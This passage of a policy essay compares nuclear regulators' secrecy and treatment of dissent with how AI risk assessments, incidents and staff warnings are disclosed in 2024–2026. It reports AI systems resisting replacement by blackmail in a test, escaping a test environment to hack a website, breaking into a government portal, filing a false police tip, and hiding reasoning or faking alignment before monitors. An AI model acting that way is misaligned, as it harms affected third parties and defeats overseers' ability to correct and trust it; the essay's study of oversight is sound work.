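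Four days after Perkins's complaint, another NRC engineer, Lawrence Criscione, wrote to the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, and copied in congressional staff. In *Inadequately Sized Flood Wall at Oconee Nuclear Station Could Lead to Fukushima*, Criscione (2012) pointed out that the withheld documents dealt with natural causes and construction flaws, not sabotage. He argued that if the dam was also a security weakness, the government should have protected it within months of the NRC learning of the danger in 2006. Instead, the deadline for adequate flood defences had slipped from 2011 to 2016. He admitted that he had not worked on the issue and had made only a "cursory review" of the files.

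Greenpeace obtained the full report, and HuffPost described it on 19 October. The article overstated the danger. It said the dam was far more likely to fail over 22 years than a tsunami had been to cause the Fukushima meltdowns, but an NRC commissioner had put the odds of the Fukushima disaster at 1 in 1,000 per year, higher than the dam's 1 in 3,600 per year. The NRC and Duke both said that Oconee could cope with a flood, and Duke was spending about $2 billion on upgrades, including higher barriers.

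The inspector general's office then investigated Criscione. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Regulatory Crusader*, the office told him he could resign or have his case sent to the Justice Department for prosecution. He stayed, and the department declined to prosecute. He filed a retaliation complaint, which the office settled for $15,000 while denying any wrongdoing, as the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Reaches Settlement with Nuclear Regulatory Commission OIG in Whistleblower Retaliation Case* (2020) records.

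The NRC investigated its own handling of the flood risk and concluded that it had acted properly. Its investigators did not interview four employees whom Criscione had suggested. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2017), an independent agency that handles whistleblower cases, called the findings "reasonable" in a letter to the president. But it said that Criscione and other experts still raised "serious concerns", and urged the NRC to use their expertise. On 31 March 2025 the NRC renewed Oconee's licences for another twenty years, while an appeal in the case was pending.

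The NRC has since removed more from the public files. In September 2013 it gave PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, a copy of Criscione's letter. After a review in November 2024, it published a version of his covering email that redacted how soon the reactors would melt, although HuffPost had printed Duke's timetable in 2012. In January 2025 the staff flagged the transcript of a public meeting about Oconee, *Public Meeting to Receive Comments on the Draft Site-Specific Oconee Environmental Impact*, and only a redacted version is now available.

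Security concerns could justify withholding details of what would happen if someone destroyed a dam, but not the NRC's own 2009 statement that Duke had not shown the plant to be adequately protected. The AEC had withheld the Brookhaven study without invoking security, whereas the NRC had a legal justification, which made its secrecy harder to challenge. Perkins's explanation is that the NRC was embarrassed about a problem it had known about for years. This is more plausible than the old conflict of interest, since the NRC had no reactor programme to promote, but nobody can prove it without the unreleased deliberations.

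### The case that the regulator was too slow

While critics accused the NRC of tolerating risks, supporters of nuclear power accused it of exaggerating them. They argue that delay also harms the public, because coal and gas power stations run for longer and cause air pollution and climate change. The company NuScale applied at the end of 2016 for approval of a small reactor design, spent about $500 million on the application and received final certification in January 2023. The NRC also charged applicants for its staff's time, so a longer review cost them more.

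In his May 2025 order on the NRC, President Trump pointed out that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. This is weaker evidence of slow regulation than it appears, because the NRC had licensed other reactors that utilities chose not to build. In 2017 the owners of two half-built reactors in South Carolina abandoned them after spending about $9 billion. Regulation and poor construction management both added to costs, while cheap gas and slow growth in electricity demand made new reactors less attractive to build.

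Some reformers also wanted the agency to handle internal dissent faster. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that supports advanced reactors, recommended deciding DPOs more quickly, adding ways to settle them without escalation, and scaling responses to the safety significance of the issue. This is sensible for minor disputes, but in a serious one the employee and the manager may disagree about the safety significance itself.

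### A new mission, 2024–2026

Congress responded to the complaints about delay with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which passed with large majorities from both parties. The Act required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement. Under the new version, which appears in the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the NRC must still protect public health and safety, but now by "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of civilian nuclear technology. This wording gives officials a reason to count a delayed reactor as a failure, but it differs from the AEC's dual mandate because the NRC neither develops reactors nor has a duty to find customers for them.

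The order of 23 May 2025 went further. It directed the NRC to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, cut the ACRS to the minimum the law requires, and rewrite its regulations, with proposals due in nine months and final rules in eighteen. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the order as directing the NRC to "refocus on encouraging new nuclear power development"; Congress also used the word "encourage" in 1954.

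In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and former chairman. Hanson said the president had given no cause, although the law allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The White House said that organisations work better when their leaders work towards the same goals. Congress had created a five-member commission partly so that its members could disagree, so this reasoning may be better suited to a department carrying out a president's policy.

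A second order of 23 May 2025 directed the Energy Department to approve some test reactors under its own authority, without an NRC licence, and set a goal of having three running by 4 July 2026. The department had long overseen its own reactors, but these were to be privately built. Because the department also inherited the AEC's reactor development work, a single agency again promotes the technology and judges its safety for these reactors.

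The NRC's proposed hearing rules, published in March 2026, would affect outside critics most. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General, the rules would set deadlines, end the agency's duty to produce a file of documents for each hearing, and allow only lawyers to represent another person or group. Under this last restriction, Daniel Ford, an economist, could not have questioned witnesses on behalf of the Union of Concerned Scientists at Indian Point in 1971.

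The same report covers two investigations during the overhaul. In one, an employee or contractor had apparently released information about a draft radiation rule, but investigators could not identify the person. The report does not give the leaker's motive. The order had told the NRC to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk, and its requirement to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable". Public comment on the proposal ran until 31 August 2026. Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026), an opinion piece, attacked the proposal for weakening protection for workers and communities.

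The other investigation began with an allegation that the NRC had abandoned its goal of keeping core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. The NRC had let some plants test certain valves every six years instead of every two. The valves keep high-pressure reactor water out of weaker pipes, including some used for emergency cooling. The inspector general did not substantiate the allegation and found no immediate safety problem. But in its published approval, the NRC did not explain, in terms an interested citizen could follow, why it had departed from positions it had held for decades.

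By November 2026 the NRC had also issued a construction permit, ahead of schedule, for four 80-megawatt gas-cooled reactors beside a chemical plant at Seadrift, Texas. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the approval "reckless" in a statement reprinted as *Approval of Construction of Four Containment-Free Reactors is Another Clear Sign* (Lyman, 2026). X-energy designed the reactors without a conventional containment and relies mainly on ceramic coatings around tiny fuel particles to hold in radioactivity. Such coatings have performed well in tests, but nobody has built this reactor design in the United States.

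## Who writes, edits and releases AI risk assessments, 2024–2026

The companies that develop the most capable AI models assess what harm their models could do, and governments also test some of the models. Writers on AI policy often compare AI with nuclear technology but rarely discuss how the AEC handled its own findings. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and it does not mention the AEC. Many of the works concern the invention of the bomb, rivalry between states, or treaties, while a newer group concerns domestic safety rules. Proposals in the newer group include requiring developers to show that a risk is below a set threshold before they go ahead, giving the regulator its own technical experts, and basing liability for AI disasters on the nuclear insurance laws.

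Hatz reports Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 argument that secrecy can severely damage an organisation's ability to deliberate. The AEC did not tell the Joint Committee about the semiscale tests, which supports this view.

Critics of the analogy point out that AI is software, which changes quickly and is hard to monitor, and that experts disagree more about its dangers. Private companies also lead its development, whereas the government controlled nuclear technology from the start. Hatz replies that a comparison can still provide warnings when the cases differ. That seems right, but two differences matter a good deal here. The AEC paid for its studies and held the papers, while an AI company pays for and holds the studies of its own product. The details of an AI test can also be dangerous. A full account of how a model breaks into computers might help a criminal do so, whereas Brookhaven's drafts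 would not have helped anyone make a hole in a containment.

| | AEC reactor studies | AI developers' own assessments | US government tests of AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The AEC | The developer | The government; the developer usually provides access |
| Who sees drafts | AEC officials, laboratories and sometimes industry | The developer's staff; outside testers see parts | Officials; developers may get feedback |
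| Who decides on release | The AEC | The developer, subject to some state and EU rules | The agency and, in 2026, the White House |
| What can force disclosure | Congress; lawsuits under the 1966 public information law | State and EU rules, subpoenas and lawsuits | Congress; the same information law, with its exemptions |

### What developers publish about themselves

Developers usually publish a report called a system card or model card with each major model, and some of the findings are unflattering. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its o3 model made up facts about people more often than the model before it. The next month Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced in a fictional test scenario. The AEC seldom volunteered anything comparable about a reactor it was about to license.

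An alarming finding can also help the company that publishes it. When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, it was both giving a warning and describing a very capable product. Similarly, WASH-740 helped the AEC argue for the indemnity in 1957. Publishing frightening results is therefore good evidence of openness only when the results don't benefit the company, as with o3's errors.

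The developer also decides what to test, what to leave out and when to publish. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. Outside testers do not fully solve this problem because they depend on the developer for access. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. Milton Shaw's division had similar power over the Idaho laboratory's reports. But METR disclosed the arrangement in the report itself and said none of its other published reports had needed such approval. Readers of the Idaho reports learned about the editing only when Curtis Haire testified.

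### The red-teaming study that NIST did not publish

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes guidance on testing AI systems. In October 2024 it took part in a red-teaming exercise, in which researchers try to make AI systems misbehave. WIRED reported in August 2025 that a few dozen researchers had found 139 new ways to do this in two days, including getting systems to leak personal data, and had also found weaknesses in NIST's guidance.

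The team finished its report, but NIST did not publish it. According to The Decoder's summary of WIRED's article, several people familiar with the matter said officials held it back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. In a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirmed that the report had never come out, noted that this was in January 2025, and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions".

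The participant could confirm that NIST had not published the report but apparently did not know why. The political explanation rests on unnamed sources and cannot be the only one. A former NIST employee told WIRED that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden too. If the sources are right, the new administration did not need to order anything, because officials guessed what their next superiors would dislike, much as AEC officials had tried to anticipate the Joint Committee. They may have guessed wrong, because the administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for the same kind of exercise.

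As with the 1965 update, an agency withheld work it had sponsored for reasons that apparently had little to do with its quality. The stakes were lower, and the work stayed secret for months rather than eight years. Still, companies using NIST's guidance would have benefited from knowing where it failed.

### A testing centre inside the Commerce Department

NIST also houses the government's main centre for testing AI models. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up after a 2023 executive order. NIST (2024) described the institute's purpose as advancing "the science of AI safety" and addressing the risks of advanced systems. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reports that its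 name changed again, with the new initials CAISSI, after a September 2026 order told federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most of the events below took place while it was called CAISI.

The centre is industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It evaluates models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It is also supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and to help the United States dominate international standards.

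This conflict is milder than the AEC's because the centre does not build AI models and cannot license or ban them. It tests American models under voluntary agreements. But publishing a damaging report on an American model may make the centre's other work harder, since foreign regulators could cite the report and the developer could stop cooperating.

In June 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see. Ted Budd, a Republican senator who supported the administration's security aims, objected in a letter of 26 June (U.S. Senate, 2026). He asked the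 White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers.

CAISI continued to publish some assessments. It released one of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had issued in June. In July, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's online publication list also includes a notice about a third Chinese model, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. The list shows no assessment devoted to an American model since a joint American and British test in late 2024, so the reported order may have changed less than the headlines suggested.

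One would expect an agency with a duty to promote American technology to publish the faults of foreign models and keep quiet about those of domestic ones. An innocent explanation is also possible, because anyone can download and test these Chinese models, whereas CAISI gets early access to American models through agreements with companies that want their secrets kept. Both explanations could be true, and there isn't enough in the published record to distinguish between them.

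In the joint report on Kimi K3, CAISI published a chart of how far Kimi K3 and other models got through each stage of developing an attack on software. The government could presumably publish similar scores for a closed American model without helping attackers much, since it published these for a model that anyone can download. It would have a better reason to withhold the methods of attack.

Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to Lutnick in August about reports that CAISI no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan had called for such research. He also asked why CAISI had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. One CAISI director had lost the post in April after four days, and the next had resigned in July after three months. Khanna relied on press reports for much of this and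 raised it as questions.

### The pre-release framework

The executive order behind the reported pause, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", dates from 2 June 2026. The House Republican Policy Committee's document of the same title (2026) summarises the order's policy as promoting both innovation and security. The order directed agencies to write a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. It classified the process for measuring a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and the threshold at which a model would fall under the framework, but not the framework itself.

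The order also said it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which were unavailable for nineteen days. On 26 June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, argues that companies can no longer treat such requests as optional. A White House official denied this in a CNBC story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), saying the White House does not approve private companies' releases. OpenAI's conduct fits the think tank's description better, although a company might also agree to a delay because it shares the government's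 concern.

On 3 August the White House announced that its AI framework was complete but would not say what was in it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and Fortune (2026) reported that they had submitted edits. Forlini (2026) wrote that only a select group of companies would know the details. A White House official told Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the details being unclassified did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reported that the framework covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and left out models that anyone can download.

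The Atomic Industrial Forum saw Brookhaven's drafts in 1965, but the public and Congress did not. The comparison with the AI companies is imperfect because they were commenting on a procedure, not on findings about their products. Agencies routinely consult the companies a rule will affect, but they normally publish the rule.

The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that supporters of secrecy cited national security and noted that the document was still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, accepted that the government might need to classify its tests but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) points to export controls on encryption as a useful precedent. For decades the rules stated publicly how strong an encryption product could be before it needed review, while the government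 kept its assessment methods secret. De Mooy suggests a similar public trigger for AI, based on a measure such as a model's ability or the computing power used to train it. Computing power is easy to measure in advance, but developers can stay below a limit or improve a model later with little extra computing, so it works better as a first screen than as a measure of danger. De Mooy also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

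These proposals would keep the dangerous details secret. They would also let outsiders check whether the government treated rival companies alike, which matters because officials were choosing which outside organisations got early access. De Mooy put the number of these organisations at about 100 and found no published criteria for choosing them. In a letter, senators asked for a public framework set out in law and an unclassified reply within 30 days (U.S. Senate, 2026).

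### The lawsuit over the framework

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group critical of the administration, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), published on the group's website, explains that it sued on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The group then narrowed its request to the records it most wanted.

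On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. It said that it could not safely release even part of one. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with the group. The table is based on a summary of the government's letter in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

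| What the government withheld | Pages | Grounds it gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security from May 2026, cited as the record of the legal authority | 7 | Internal advice |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could have early access | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

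The government seems to have a stronger case for withholding the partner lists than for withholding the whole framework. The partner lists came from companies' confidential customer lists, and a hostile state might want to know who had an unreleased hacking tool. The official who spoke to Axios in August had implied that the framework was unclassified, but by October the government was citing the exemption for classified national security information. It may have classified the document in the meantime, or the text may repeat the secret threshold. Neither would obviously justify withholding any time limits or appeal process in the framework. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims in early November.

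*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists other things outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with allied governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two sources are not independent.

In 1972 the AEC released its memoranda on emergency cooling after intervenors threatened to sue for them. The present administration has resisted such pressure more strongly, partly because it can cite national security, as the NRC did over the Oconee dam. The AEC withheld findings about danger in 1965, while the records in Protect Democracy's lawsuit mostly concern rules and access. The government may also hold test results, but Protect Democracy had not asked for them.

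### What California and the European Union require

Two sets of rules now limit developers' freedom to keep risk assessments private. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most strictly to developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is powerful enough for the Act's safety duties to apply. Developers can show that they comply with those duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which the EU published in July 2025.

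| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | The developer's safety framework; with each new model, a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Summaries of the framework and the model report, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
| What only officials get | Summaries of risks from models used inside the company; incident reports | The full framework and a detailed report on each model; incident reports |
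| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Between 2 and 15 days, depending on the harm |

European officials therefore see more than California's do, but California's law probably serves the public better. A developer in California can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must keep the full text for five years and, where possible, describe the kind of material it removed and why. The AEC had no such duty in 1965, when it left the damage estimates out of its letter to Holifield.

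SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The developer still carries out the assessment and writes the summary, so an omission might go unnoticed unless an official or an employee objected. Companies sometimes use their most advanced models only internally. California's emergency services office receives summaries of the risks from these models, but state law exempts the summaries from public records requests.

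### How long incidents take to come out

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The law firm Spencer Fane describes one of them as an unreleased research prototype. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. That is a long list for a company to publish about its own products, and outsiders would have struggled to discover some of the cases.

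Those affected by an incident sometimes learned about it months later. In June an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, according to the magazine Information Age. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, complained that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it.

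These delays are about as long as the AEC's over the semiscale results, but the cause may differ. The AEC chose to wait, whereas a company may take weeks to notice what one of its agents has done. Outsiders need to know when the company found out to judge a delay fairly, which is why California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery.

The new rules would probably not have required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, although it also counts some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Neither California nor the EU can require a developer to report to a government elsewhere. De Mooy mentions a bill in Congress that would make the Commerce Department notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious AI incident, but the bill would not help if the developer had not reported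 the incident.

The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to private companies, so Protect Democracy could not have used it to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for their files. Government investigators can subpoena them. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to both companies. According to CBS News, it wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, among other things. But when the FTC obtains documents by subpoena, federal law generally exempts them from public records requests. Unless the FTC brings a case or the companies publish the files, its investigators may be the only outsiders who read them.

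## Staff who raise safety concerns about AI, 2024–2026

Employees of AI developers see test results and incidents that the companies do not publish. In early 2024 researchers leaving OpenAI could lose their shares if they did not promise never to criticise the company. By late 2026 OpenAI had dropped that threat, California had given some AI employees legal protection, and researchers still working at Anthropic were warning in public that AI might kill everyone. But developers still fire people in disputes that involve safety, and outsiders usually cannot check why.

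### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI made departing employees agree never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked nearly $2 million by refusing. After the press coverage, OpenAI said it would release former employees from the agreements.

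In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks they feared involved nothing illegal. AI News' *AI pioneers turn whistleblowers* lists their four demands. They wanted companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement terms and punishing critics, to set up an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and to let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protected trade secrets. They also wanted companies not to retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

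OpenAI has partly met the first two demands. In October 2024 it became the first leading AI developer to publish its policy on raising concerns, which includes an anonymous channel. It has not accepted the fourth demand, since its current policy lists media leaks of confidential information as misconduct. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI employee who signed the letter, gave the company credit for dropping the exit terms. But he warned that staff might still fear "being fired and sued for damages", according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*.

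### Research on harm to the economy

The complaint most like the AEC's editing of the Idaho reports concerns economic research. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he wrote that his team was torn between doing real research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Four unnamed people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might damage the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* quotes OpenAI's reply that it had only widened the team's scope.

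Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that he was not against discussing hard subjects. He argued that a company that releases AI has to take responsibility for the results and "build the solutions". His position is compatible with the complaint, because a company that wants papers to offer solutions may hold back one that only describes a problem. Cunningham's message is good evidence that he felt under pressure. The evidence that OpenAI suppressed particular findings is weaker, since none of these accounts identifies an unpublished study that outsiders could judge.

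### The dismissals at OpenAI

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues concede that almost nobody could prove the firing was retaliation.

OpenAI's dismissal of three employees became public on 1 October 2026. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the Hugging Face hack. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang managed programmes on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They replied a week later in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety committees.

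Their accounts differ from one another as well as from OpenAI's:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job and that the company was still writing the rules during the investigation.
- **Wang** says that OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT staff to remove it. She admits opening a sensitive message by accident and says she told the executive within minutes.
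- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it. He says that he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and understood that senior colleagues supported the work.

All three deny leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's latest model might be harder to monitor. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give specific reasons or link the firings to METR. OpenAI later said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

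The three gave a detailed account under their own names, and Wang's includes a fact that does not help her. But they have an obvious interest in the outcome, and OpenAI has not published its evidence. Both sides could be partly right if the three broke rules the company had not previously enforced. The letter's complaint about fear among their former colleagues does not depend on who is right, because employees cannot be sure how to avoid an offence if they do not know what it was.

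The three also worried that OpenAI would use the firings to limit METR's access. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. OpenAI told NPR that it had not abandoned its safety commitment (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). By early December the White House had given leading developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, so more employees will soon need to know what they may tell an auditor.

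### Warnings from Anthropic and from unnamed staff

Other researchers have criticised their employers openly and kept their jobs. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on AI training research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that two senior Anthropic employees then agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that employees were more worried the more senior they were.

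There is no report that Anthropic punished either man, and the press still described Hubinger as its alignment lead in late November. This shows tolerance, but it was not a severe test, because Hubinger and Marks were not far from company policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, soon published his own essay calling for the industry to slow down. Anthropic might respond differently to an employee who disclosed a damaging test result that it wanted to keep private.

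Coxon's resignation quickly drew politicians' attention. It was the main motive for a bipartisan Senate safety bill, according to unnamed sources cited in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). The speaker of the New York City Council also invited Coxon to testify at a hearing in October.

In November more than two dozen unnamed sources described fears about unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports their claim that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when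 it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

This many sources are unlikely to have invented the disagreement, but some were outside the companies, and readers cannot examine the tests they described. A named employee supports part of their account. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote in September that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them and so will "seem aligned even when they are not".

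### Who the law protects

The table sets out the main protections for people who work at AI companies. The last row is a proposal.

| Rule | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | All employees | Suspected breaches of the law, including SB 53 | Government agencies; managers; colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem |
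| SB 53's additional protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law is broken | California's attorney general; federal authorities; managers; similar employees with authority to investigate |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and others | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company; national or EU authorities; the public in limited cases |
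| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees; a version in the defence bill adds contractors | Breaches of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security | People inside the company or outside authorities |

SB 53 also bans contracts that stop the employees in the second row from making these reports, according to the text on FindLaw. Under the law, OpenAI could not use a non-disparagement agreement to keep such an employee from going to the attorney general. It is unclear how many employees that row includes. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition "quite narrow". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* argues that the definition probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety, but that a court may have to decide.

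The bigger gap is the narrow definition of catastrophic risk. The risk must meet the law's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a model committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face hack might not have been protected, because it would have been hard to show that the damage could be so large. New York's general law, by contrast, can protect an employee who warns of serious harm to one person.

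California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 per cent of $500 million, the yearly revenue above which SB 53's strictest duties apply. The employee's right to sue is a better deterrent. Once an employee shows that raising a concern contributed to the punishment, the company must prove that it would have done the same anyway. This rule addresses the difficulty in Curtis Haire's case at the Idaho laboratory, where the timing was suspicious but nobody could prove a motive. However, the law does not cover contractors or outside evaluators.

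California's law also does not protect disclosures to journalists or to a private evaluator such as METR. If Korbak's account is right, the law would not have protected his contacts with METR, though it might have protected a safety warning to his own managers.

The EU directive covers many more people, and it can protect someone who goes to the press after the authorities have failed to act or when the danger is imminent. But it protects only reports of breaches of EU law, so it may not help with a risk that the AI Act does not address. It is also uncertain how much it would help an employee in California.

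Federal law protects government employees who report a substantial and specific danger, and this would cover staff at NIST. It has no general equivalent for employees of private companies. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By early December, there was no sign that Congress had enacted either.

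California's protections could also have been at risk. A Senate draft in September would have overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that by December the three most serious bills on advanced AI left stronger state laws in place.

### What companies promise

In its revised policy of January 2026, OpenAI (2026) lets employees, contractors and interns report any good-faith concern that its technology could cause harm, which is a much broader scope than that of SB 53. They can go to the compliance team or use an anonymous line, and they may report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company first. OpenAI forbids retaliation.

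OpenAI's procedure for safety concerns commits the company to less than its procedure for misconduct reports. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to say when the review has ended. The compliance team consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. It can pass the matter to senior managers or a board committee, but OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. By contrast, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who files a Differing Professional Opinion gets a review panel, a written decision and a right of appeal.

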